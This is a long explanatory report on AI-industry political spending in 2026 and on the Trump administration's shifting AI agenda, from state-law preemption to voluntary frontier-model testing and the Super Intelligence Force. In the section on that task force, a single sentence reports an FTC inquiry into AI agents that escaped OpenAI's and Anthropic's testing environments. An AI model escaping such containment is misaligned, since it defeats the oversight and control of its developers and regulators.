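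Moffatt gave a different reason. He said Donalds understood the country was "on the cusp of a magical era" of technology, and that part of the $5 million would pay for advertising about the benefits of AI. Florida mattered to the industry because its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was pressing for state rules on AI and limits on data centres. He could not run again, so his successor would decide whether to continue the effort.

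The White House was also interested in the Florida fight. NBC, again citing an unnamed source, reported that Sacks and Budowich, by then an outside political adviser, had contacted Florida officials to oppose DeSantis's plan. Budowich and Leading the Future were therefore on the same side in Florida less than two months before he announced a separate group. NBC did not say whether he was one of the advisers Leading the Future had approached.

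Other details are consistent with an attempt to please Trump but don't prove it. Donalds was already the favourite and had raised $50 million, so he hardly needed another $5 million. Insurance Journal reported that the network's advertisements focused on Trump's endorsement and never mentioned AI. The advertisements are weak evidence, though, because the network had used similar ones in Texas, and a Trump endorsement is an obvious thing to show Republican primary voters.

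Public First's support for Donalds is another reason not to read too much into the pledge. It began supporting him in July, and by mid-August each network had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Public First opposes the preemption that Trump wants, and its advertisement praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" in protecting children from AI. Each network could find a position it liked, because Donalds had endorsed a light federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires but had also supported DeSantis's argument that states should protect children. The simplest explanation is that each network wanted the probable next governor to listen to it.

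Leading the Future paid at least part of what it had promised. It gave $3 million to a new Florida committee on 4 March, according to Jacksonville Today (2026), and WGCU (2026) reported that the committee spent $2 million on advertisements for Donalds that month.

The network probably made the pledge partly to repair relations with the White House. Because Florida leans heavily Republican, the network could support Trump's candidate for governor without upsetting many Democrats in Congress. But the pledge did not address the original complaint that the network might help Democrats win in the House.

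### How Leading the Future answered

Vlasto, Moffatt and the donors whom NBC approached in October did not respond to its requests for comment. Five days after NBC's article, Axios first reported on Build American AI. In a statement to Axios, Moffatt and Vlasto accused "ideological groups" of spreading misinformation but did not address the White House's criticism. By 24 November the network had begun a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy, according to a CNBC article that Newsio (2025) republished. Trump wanted the same policy, but the network had favoured it since its launch, so the campaign may not have been a concession.

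Vlasto publicly justified the network by pointing to competition with China. "Who in the world would you rather have controlling that process?" he asked Weigel in November. "The United States or China?" Trump made much the same argument for his AI policy, but that argument gives donors no reason to favor either American party.

The network kept endorsing Democrats after Innovation Council Action launched. On 8 May 2026, nearly six weeks after the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the network was backing three more: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needed regulation. Vlasto told Axios that the network would keep building "a broad coalition of policymakers" who put "the politics and extremes aside".

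## What was the Trump AI agenda the group promised to defend?

Budowich's test for politicians was whether they stood with the president on AI. When the group launched on 29 March 2026, three public documents set out the president's position: an action plan from July 2025, an executive order from December and recommendations to Congress that the White House had released nine days earlier. The plan and the order mostly told federal agencies what to do. The recommendations asked for a national law that would override many state AI laws. Congress had already declined twice in 2025 to pass such a law.

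### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents AI as a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win. Sacks signed its introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The government's web summary of the plan lists 30 goals. Half are about developing and using AI faster. The rest cover data centres, chip factories and electricity at home, and exports, chip controls and security abroad.

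Agencies could start on much of this without a new law. Under the plan, the White House budget office would find regulations that slowed AI and work with agencies to repeal them. The plan also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had opened under President Biden. The government would buy advanced language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". On 23 July Trump signed orders on "woke AI" in government, data centre permits and AI exports, according to the official list in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

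The plan was fairly cautious about state laws. Sacks and his colleagues wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, and that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" ones. They did not ask Congress to override either kind. Trump went further in the speech that introduced the plan, calling for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", according to R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

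The plan sought to remove rules, but its goals also included research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and government testing of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, for national security risks. In 2026 Trump's advisers would argue over how far to take that testing.

### The December order against state AI laws

By November 2025 Trump was saying that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation. The White House had an order ready but held it back after Republican lawmakers complained that it violated the rights of the states, Reason (2025) reported. Trump signed an order on 11 December. Under *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the Federal Register published it:

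- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of state laws that the administration considered onerous.
- States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions for their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC would explain when existing federal law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers.
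- Sacks and Kratsios would write a recommendation for Congress.

These tools had limits. A lawsuit usually challenges one law at a time and succeeds only if a judge agrees. The broadband condition applied only as far as federal law allowed, and a state could give up the money and keep its law. The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump said might force AI models to give false results.

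The order gave Sacks's office a part in almost everything. The task force, the commerce secretary, both commissions and agencies reviewing their grants had to consult the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Three months later, Sacks praised Innovation Council Action, which was campaigning for a policy he had helped to run.

### What the March 2026 framework asked for

Sacks and Kratsios delivered their recommendation on 20 March 2026, days before Sacks's term ended. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counted 27 recommendations in the four-page document. Sacks summed up their aims as the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026)). Two other parts covered workforce training and state laws.

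Some of the recommendations would have given AI companies new duties. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors were likely to use, along with features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It also asked Congress to make sure that new data centres did not raise household electricity bills. The administration said it believed that training AI on copyrighted work was legal, but it left the question to the courts. It also asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

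The part on state laws mattered most to the AI industry. Congress would stop states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be legal without it, and from penalising developers when other people break the law with their models. This would probably block state laws that make developers publish safety plans, because those laws regulate development. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning power over data centres, including the power to refuse them, and their rules for how their own schools and police use AI.

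The framework was less clear about which state child safety laws it would leave in place. In December Trump had ordered that the recommendation not propose overriding state AI laws that protect children. The framework instead protected "generally applicable" child protection laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. A state law written specifically for AI chatbots is not generally applicable, so Congress could have read the framework as overriding it.

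*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the framework a non-binding list that gave no instructions even to the executive branch. Only Congress could override state laws across the board, require age checks nationwide or shield developers from state penalties, so the group's promise to campaign for the framework meant lobbying Congress.

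### Why had Congress not passed it already?

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill. The House version would have barred states and cities from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years but left in place laws that treat AI like any other product, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025). Leading technology companies argued that the pause would give Congress time to write national rules.

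Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, so Republicans would have needed no Democratic votes. But everything in such a bill has to concern federal spending or revenue, which is probably why an early Senate draft would have withheld federal funds from states that passed their own AI laws. *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act hides a big ugly AI betrayal*, a commentary in the conservative outlet The Blaze, described this version and called the idea "as unconstitutional as it is unwise".

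Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban and passed the rest of the bill on 1 July 2025. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reported that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had turned against her own amendment on the subject. She said the ban could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass federal protections before blocking state ones. The margin probably overstates the opposition, since senators who liked the ban had little to gain by defending it once it was certain to lose.

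Trump next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Reason reported in early December that House Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed the addition because they saw it as federal overreach. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Trump signed his order a week after Reason's article.

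Blackburn wanted protections first, so a bill that included them might win her over. Representatives Greene, Massie and Roy objected to Washington taking the power at all, so a better bill might not persuade them. The Republican majority in the House was so small that three defections could defeat a bill that no Democrat supported. Trump's allies therefore had a reason to care about safe Republican seats too, since replacing a Republican who opposed preemption with one who supported it would gain a vote without affecting control of the House.

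On 18 March 2026, two days before Trump's framework came out, Blackburn released her own draft bill, the "Trump America AI Act". Alston & Bird, a law firm, found that it broadly followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, two issues that mattered to technology companies. She also proposed repealing Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

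Lawmakers kept trying to override state AI laws after the group's launch, but asked for less. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years, down from ten in the 2025 version, and that a safety group still thought it did too little about dangerous AI.

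By September, Senate negotiators were offering much more in return. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would satisfy Trump's demand for a single standard, but it would be hard to call "minimally burdensome", the phrase in both his order and his framework. The same week, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal AI regulation that year was "almost unimaginable".

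### How far did Leading the Future agree?

Since 2025, Leading the Future had campaigned for national rules in place of state ones, so it already supported the most important part of the framework. Its public statements were much less detailed than the official texts, so the two can be compared only on their main points.

| Issue | Trump's agenda in March 2026 | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
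| State AI laws | Congress should override those that burden AI | Wanted one national policy in their place |
| Federal regulation | No new regulator, with existing agencies in charge | Wanted light national rules |
| China | The United States must win the race | Used the same argument for its campaign |
| "Woke" AI and censorship | An order on government purchases, and limits on federal pressure over content | Not a theme of its campaign |
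| Who should pass the law | Congress, "with" the administration | Friendly members of both parties |

The table shows only one small policy gap, over ideology in AI models. Trump had already dealt with government purchases by executive order, so he did not need Leading the Future's help there. An AI company has little to gain from fighting over "woke" models, particularly if it needs Democratic votes.

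The difference between the two groups grows once lawmakers start to bargain. Leading the Future could support a compromise like Obernolte and Trahan's on its merits, because a three-year national standard that passes may be worth more to a company than a permanent one that fails. Innovation Council Action, which promised to defend the president's agenda, would first have to know whether he accepts the compromise. This is an inference from the groups' stated purposes, since neither published the terms it would accept.

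### Republicans who wanted their own state laws

The White House also pressured Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill to make AI companies more transparent, and the White House opposed it. He then ran for the state Senate in 2026 and won the Republican primary. His win shows that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and still win the party's nomination in a state Trump carried easily. It doesn't prove that Utah Republicans wanted AI regulation, because many local issues affect a state primary.

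Other Republican states met the same resistance. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier-model bill after the White House intervened. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill drew objections because the state might lose $900 million in federal broadband money. The threat in the December order evidently swayed some legislatures before any court had ruled on a state law.

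MultiState, which tracks state legislation, also found that the administration fought safety requirements like California's but let states go ahead with child protection rules for companion chatbots, AI programs that people use for company. Officials seem to have followed the child safety exception in the December order, even though the framework's wording was narrower.

Republicans who disagreed about state AI rules could all claim to be loyal to Trump's movement. Some put the race with China first and saw 50 sets of state rules as an obstacle. Others distrusted large technology companies and thought states should be free to restrain them, as Governor Ron DeSantis was trying to do in Florida.

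Even so, in September 2026 Basu (2026) called the president's partnership with technology investors an "unlikely marriage of convenience" that had proved durable. The article's headline, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, refers to *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors.

### The order Trump put off in May

Less than two months after the group's launch, Trump's circle was divided over the agenda itself. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. The White House had invited top AI executives, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, the lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks had left the czar's post eight weeks earlier.

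Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in private on 2 June. Under it, security agencies would develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using this scheme to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

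Accounts differ on how much Sacks achieved. BGR called the June order a "scaled-back" version of the May draft. Lennett called the two nearly identical. Pompilio (2026) agreed with Lennett in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, after comparing the signed text with a draft Politico published on 22 May. Pompilio's judgement is easier to check because both texts are public, but BGR may have meant a different draft. If Pompilio is right, Sacks delayed the order by 12 days and changed little in it.

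The order did not contradict the agenda the group had promised to defend. The Action Plan had called for testing frontier models for security risks, and the March framework had asked Congress to ensure that security agencies had the skills to understand such models, including by consulting their developers. Those were general aims, whereas the order created a procedure with deadlines and named officials. Politicians could justify opposing it as a defense of innovation or supporting it as following the president.

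### From voluntary tests to the Super Intelligence Force

The argument continued through the summer. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported in early September that the administration was divided at home while asking other countries to follow its lead. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails. Yet that same month, Basu described Trump himself as "all gas, no brakes".

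The White House settled on promises from the companies. Around the end of September, executives of Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the one-page document set no penalties or timetable, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

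On 29 September, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition would help decide which state laws were affected if Congress ever used it in a preemption law.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan noted that the task force had no budget and no legal authority. Ferguson's FTC had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which the task force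 was supposed to work with, over AI agents that escaped the companies' testing environments.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the split. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department managed those reviews, and unnamed sources told Curi that it had already examined top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worried that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among the companies building frontier models.

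### What did "Trump's AI agenda" mean by November?

By the elections, Trump's AI agenda still included the March demand for a light national standard that would override state laws. Congress had not passed one when the task force began work. The agenda also included voluntary arrangements, all made after the group's launch. Companies could let the government examine their most powerful models, and many had promised to police themselves. Trump still opposed slowing AI down because he thought restrictions could help China, The American Bazaar reported.

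Sacks and the White House agreed on state laws and the danger of falling behind, but disagreed on how closely the government should examine new models. His view was closer to the Action Plan he had signed in 2025, which quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Trump listened to Sacks in May but still signed the order. In October, Trump made Clayton, an intelligence official, the new AI czar. But he also named Michael, who shared Sacks's doubts, as one of the task force's leaders, so Sacks's side had not lost.

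This made Innovation Council Action's promise to defend the president's AI agenda awkward. Sacks had endorsed the group, but Wiles now leaned towards more oversight than he wanted, and both could fairly claim to speak for that agenda. A candidate could still satisfy both of them on state laws, but "standing with the president" no longer had one clear meaning on the testing of new models.

The task force was unlikely to settle the matter before the 2026 elections. It had 120 days to do its work. Counted from Trump's announcement, that period would end around 1 February 2027, a month after the new Congress was due to take office. Kupor told Curi that it was too early to know what the task force would recommend. He said rigid legislation might quickly become obsolete, and suggested that different federal agencies might each regulate part of AI.

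## How did the group set itself apart from the earlier ones?

Innovation Council Action openly tied itself to the president. The New York Times contrasted it with the earlier groups in its report on the launch, calling it "explicitly aligned with the Trump operation". Budowich had worked for Trump for years, Sacks gave the group his blessing, and it promised to promote Trump's record on AI. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum reported that Trump or his staff would have a formal say in its decisions.

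The group's tie to Trump changed which candidates it could support. Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios in April 2026 that they would judge candidates by "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". A candidate of either party could meet that test by promising to support such a framework. Budowich wanted politicians who "stand with the president", and few Democrats could say that in an election year, whatever they thought about AI. His launch statements did not mention a party, but Popular Information described the group as dedicated to boosting Republicans.

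Because of this purpose, Trump's endorsements also mattered more to Innovation Council Action than to Leading the Future. Leading the Future risked only annoying Trump if it backed a candidate he opposed, while Innovation Council Action would contradict its own purpose by doing so.

### The four groups compared

| | Innovation Council Action | Leading the Future | Meta's committees | Public First |
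|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Taylor Budowich in public; two of three listed directors are executives at Sacks's firm | Republican Zac Moffatt and Democrat Josh Vlasto | Republican Brian Baker and a Democratic consulting firm run the national committee | Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart |
| Party stance | Aligned with Trump | Backs both parties | Backs both parties, mainly in state races | Backs both parties |
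| Test for support | Support for Trump's AI agenda | Commitment to a national AI framework | Support for AI development and the US technology industry | Support for stronger AI safeguards |
| Policy aim | Pass Trump's framework, which would override many state AI laws | One light set of national rules | Stop state bills that Meta considers burdensome | Keep state AI laws and make AI companies more open |
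| Donor disclosure | The nonprofit need not name donors, and Budowich did not plan to | Super PACs name donors; the nonprofit need not | Meta announced that it was paying | Super PACs name donors; the nonprofit has named only Anthropic |

All three earlier networks put Republicans and Democrats in charge together. Meta's national committee paired Baker, a Republican, with the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions, but the people who complained to NBC News in October 2025 objected only to Leading the Future. Baker's contacts may have helped Meta with Trump's side. Mark Zuckerberg had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his own relationships with Republican officials, according to Quartz, which cited The New York Times. Another possible reason is that Meta was spending on state contests, which could not lose Republicans the House.

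Meta also had its own concerns. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) listed three aims for the national committee: defending American technology companies, promoting AI progress and "putting parents in charge" of how children use apps and AI. The third matters especially to a social media company. The Daily Signal reported that juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable in March 2026 for harming young people's mental health.

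Public First was the only one of the four groups that wanted to keep state AI laws. The Texas Tribune (2026) found two more specific demands on the group's website: that whistleblowers at AI companies get legal protection, and that companies building advanced AI tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

Leading the Future was much closer to Innovation Council Action on policy, and it also claimed to be working with the administration. Nathan Leamer, who runs its nonprofit, told The Daily Signal that the group wanted a national framework adopted "in partnership with the administration".

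The two groups differed more clearly on secrecy. Leading the Future ran super PACs alongside its nonprofit, as Public First did, but Innovation Council Action announced only a nonprofit, so a donor could help Trump's AI campaign without Democrats, customers or employees finding out. That might appeal to a company that also wanted Democratic votes for a federal law. Publicly known donors had already become a problem for Leading the Future. Axios reported that advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats in April, urging them to refuse the network's help.

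### The scorecard

Innovation Council Action planned to score members of Congress and use the results to decide whom to support or oppose. Reports differed on how far along the scorecard was. Macias, citing Axios, wrote on the day of the launch that the group had developed one. Birnbaum wrote the next day that it was still compiling scorecards. In mid-April, Axios said only that the group planned to use one. These reports could all be true if the group had a draft it hadn't finished.

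The only known scoring criterion is how far a lawmaker has supported Trump's AI agenda. None of these reports explained which votes or statements would count, or how much weight each would carry. The group does not seem to have published any scores. When Transformer reviewed its public activity in June, it found mainly videos and social media posts. Hashim did not mention a scorecard in his November article on the group's directors.

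Leading the Future had planned a scorecard first. Its launch statement, published by the business news site Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), assigned "legislative scorecard production" to its nonprofits. Its scores would measure something different, presumably support for the industry's policies, so a lawmaker could earn a high score while opposing Trump on everything else.

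Scoring members of Congress on AI is hard because they have cast few useful votes on it. The clearest was the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, but almost every Republican senator would fail on it, so the group could not use it to separate Trump's supporters from his opponents. The group would have had to use weaker evidence, such as bills that members sponsored, letters they signed and interviews they gave. That would leave a lot to the scorer's discretion.

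A scorecard also covers only sitting members of Congress, so it is mainly useful for putting pressure on them. Newcomers running for open seats usually have no voting record to score, and a questionnaire would work better for them. The Texas Tribune reported that many candidates in Texas signalled their views on their campaign websites. Jessica Steinmann, for example, promised to cut regulations to keep the United States ahead of China on AI.

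The group could use a low score against a Democrat in a close district during the general election, for example by advertising that the member was helping China win the AI race. It could use a Republican's low score in the primary, where voters may not care much about AI policy but many care whether their representative supports Trump. A poor rating from Trump's former aide could hurt a Republican more than criticism from an AI company would.

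The group might not need to spend anything on such a race, because a Republican who expected a low score could raise it by sponsoring a preemption bill. But for this threat to work, the group had to tell members their scores, and it needed money and a challenger. Texas and Illinois had already held their primaries when the group launched, so most members there were safe from a primary challenge until 2028.

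### How would a loyal Republican who opposed preemption fare?

A hypothetical Republican congresswoman with a safe seat might support Trump on nearly everything but refuse to vote to override her state's law on AI chatbots.

She fails Leading the Future's stated test. The network's first target, Alex Bores, co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, Gizmodo reported. Leading the Future could pay for a primary challenger against her who favoured preemption, though it might decide that a sitting member with a safe seat was too expensive to beat. Her loyalty to Trump would help her only because attacking her might anger the White House.

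Innovation Council Action's judgement of a politician would depend on how it weighted its scorecard. Suppose it gave equal marks for supporting five parts of Trump's agenda: overriding state laws, faster permits for data centres, AI exports, keeping "woke" AI out of government and not creating a new regulator. A politician who supported everything except overriding state laws would score 80 percent. If overriding state laws counted for half the marks and the other four shared the rest, she would score 50 percent.

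A hypothetical Democrat who agrees with everything except the order on "woke" AI would score 80 percent under the first system and 87.5 percent under the second. On AI alone, he would tie with or beat the loyal Republican.

If the group followed its own scores, it would sometimes have to prefer Democrats who opposed Trump on everything but AI. That would repeat the problem Trump's side had with Leading the Future. To avoid it, the group would need to include general loyalty to Trump in the scores or ignore them when they favored such Democrats.

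Trump's endorsement would probably protect the congresswoman, because a group that existed to support him could hardly campaign against his chosen candidate. Without it, she would be a natural target, since a challenge in a safe seat would not endanger the majority.

Some real Republicans come close to this case. In July 2026 Public First's nonprofit announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The project began with more than $7 million in advertising for Republicans who backed AI regulation, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The Republicans it supported included Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and Byron Donalds, the candidate for governor of Florida.

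Leading the Future also advertised for Donalds, so groups may apply their tests loosely. A strong candidate with Trump's support can win their backing despite a mixed record on state laws, at least when he is running for governor and would not vote on a federal bill.

### From "hoaxes" to listening

Budowich's first statements were mostly about Trump, and his purpose was to make sure that Trump did not fight alone. "He built the framework, he's leading from the front," Budowich told Macias. He also said that America would win the AI race against China. He did not say what voters would gain from AI, although Birnbaum noted that the group's website promised "American prosperity". Leading the Future had also warned about China when it launched, but its leaders described their purpose as making sure that "innovation wins".

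The newsletter Popular Information called the website "barebones" and found that it featured materials from the Trump White House. It also found that the group had created, and later taken offline, pages that described concerns about AI's effect on jobs, data centres' energy use and AI safety as "hoaxes". The pages came to light because Bing had indexed them.

The article is good evidence that the pages were once online, but it comes from a single outlet openly critical of the group. It quotes only the word "hoaxes", does not reproduce the arguments, and does not establish who wrote the pages or why the group removed them. The pages could have been drafts that nobody meant to publish, but they still show how someone working on the site considered answering the public's worries.

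The word "hoax" fit poorly with the policies the group was promoting. Trump's framework and Action Plan included proposals on electricity bills, worker training and security tests for advanced models, so a group that dismissed all worries about these issues as hoaxes would have contradicted the president it wanted to help.

It would also have offended many conservatives. Six days before Innovation Council Action launched, a coalition called Alliance for a Better Future began campaigning for tougher AI rules. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that the coalition called its work "pro-family advocacy" and was ready to spend on polling and publicity. Other AI groups responded to the public mood by avoiding the subject. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements by the AI super PACs in Texas did not mention AI, at a time when polls showed that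 most voters were sceptical of it.

Through the spring, Innovation Council Action put out upbeat messages about AI that reached few people. In late April it posted a YouTube video that praised American AI companies and included a clip of Trump. The video had 15 views when Transformer checked in June. The group's X account shared good news about AI and footage from Sacks's podcast, *All-In*.

By August, data centres were dividing Trump's supporters. Amy Kremer, a founder of the conservative Tea Party movement, began a national bus tour against the expansion of data centres and argued that residents were subsidising wealthy corporations (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). On 24 August, *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the president was standing by the construction.

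Shortly afterwards Budowich said that companies should listen to communities about data centres. This was much milder than calling worries about their energy use a hoax, and gentler than Trump's statement that communities rejecting data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*, published on 1 September.

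Budowich may not have changed his policy, since a company can listen to a town's objections and build anyway. His remark also fitted Trump's March framework, which left states the power to refuse data centres. It was only about data centres, while the deleted pages had also covered jobs and safety. The most likely reason for the softer tone is that Republican candidates had to win votes in the places where people were objecting. Blaming companies for not listening let them sympathise with residents without opposing Trump. Sledge reported that AI super PACs were also changing tactics by late October because of a backlash in both parties.

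The group continued to court Trump's supporters. According to Hashim, it sponsored an AI policy event in August with the right-wing news site Breitbart News, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke there.

### A rival or an addition?

Birnbaum treated the group as an addition to the AI industry's existing campaign, writing that its launch added "new heft." Transformer similarly wrote that people it did not name had seen the group as a solution to the White House's displeasure with Leading the Future. On this view, donors could keep funding a bipartisan network and also pay for a pro-Trump one.

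The two groups said little about each other in public. Budowich did not mention Leading the Future in the launch statements he gave to Fox News, and Moffatt and Vlasto did not mention his group when they explained their own plans to Axios in April. The groups could have been allies, who would have no reason to argue, or competitors, who would have good reason to be polite if they wanted money from the same few investors.

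The two groups' interests could conflict in some races but not in others. In a safe Republican seat, both could support the same candidate who favored preemption, and a second source of money would help. In a close district where Leading the Future backed a Democrat, Innovation Council Action would have to support the Republican or stay out. They could also compete for donors, although someone as rich as Greg Brockman could give to both. In July, after Innovation Council Action had launched, Leading the Future still had about $31 million and could enter more races, Axios reported.

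Public First was an opponent. When Public First launched its project for Republicans, its co-founder Chris Stewart accused AI executives of telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation". The view he criticized was close to Innovation Council Action's position, and both groups now wanted to persuade Republicans that their own view was the conservative one.

In the autumn Innovation Council Action also argued against some AI companies, which were asking the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sacks opposed the idea and warned of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Hashim reported that the group repeated his argument on social media. If AI companies were funding the group, those asking for a slowdown were probably not among them, but this is a guess because the donors are secret.

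## Who ran the group, and did the $100 million appear?

A political committee called Innovation Council PAC closed at the end of April 2026, a month after the group's launch, without raising or spending any money. Three days after the November elections, Hashim wrote that he could find no record of the group giving to any other PAC either. His article named the group's three directors, who did not include Budowich.

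### A committee with no money

Innovation Council PAC dated from October 2025, the month after Budowich left the White House. Its treasurer was Charles Gantt, who was also an officer and director of the nonprofit, Innovation Council Action. Transformer looked through federal and state records in June and found that Gantt had filed to dissolve the nonprofit on 29 April 2026, filed to revoke the dissolution 11 minutes later, and filed to terminate the PAC the next day.

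The simplest explanation for the 11 minutes is that Gantt meant to close the PAC but filed the papers for the nonprofit with nearly the same name, then noticed the mistake and closed the right one a day later. Someone may also have decided to shut down the whole operation and then changed their mind. Both explanations are guesses, because the group has not publicly explained what happened.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the PAC as a super PAC with zero dollars raised, spent and in hand as of 30 April. The tracker collects its figures from FEC filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

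When Transformer asked about the closure, a spokesperson for the group said that earlier reporting on its spending and structure was still accurate and "was never tied to the PAC in question". The spokesperson dismissed the story as the "wishful thinking" of people who had failed to interest more reputable publications in it. Transformer answered that nobody had tipped it off and that it had checked the FEC's website out of curiosity.

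The PAC and the nonprofit were clearly connected, since they shared a name and a web address and Gantt was involved in both. But the spokesperson may have meant only that the group never planned to run the $100 million through this committee. A new super PAC needs little more than a treasurer and a registration form, so closing one in April did not rule out election spending in the autumn. Hashim mentioned no successor in November.

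Gantt was also the treasurer of MAGA Inc, Budowich's former super PAC. This is weak evidence that MAGA Inc had any say in the new group, because professional treasurers often keep the books of several committees at once. But it suggests Budowich staffed the group with people he already knew.

### The three directors

Innovation Council Action is a Utah corporation, and a recent state filing lists its directors as Mark Woolway, Brian Murray and Chris Applegate. Woolway is the president of Craft Ventures, Sacks's venture capital firm, and Murray is its chief operating officer and a partner. Hashim called the filing the clearest sign yet of Sacks's ties to the group.

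A Craft spokesperson told Hashim that the firm "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in their personal capacity. The statement that Craft is not a donor would still be true if Woolway, Murray or Sacks had given their own money, though there is no evidence that any of them did. The claim that Craft is not involved is harder to accept, because its president and its chief operating officer hold two of the three board seats. The law does distinguish between a firm and its executives acting personally, and OpenAI drew the same distinction about Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future.

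The filing does not show who controlled the group when it launched. Transformer described Gantt as a director in April, but he is not on the later list, so the board had probably changed. Hashim did not report when Woolway and Murray joined. If they were already directors in 2025, then while Sacks was helping to write Trump's AI policy, two of his senior colleagues were overseeing a group that would campaign for it. If they joined in the summer of 2026, Sacks had already left his post as czar.

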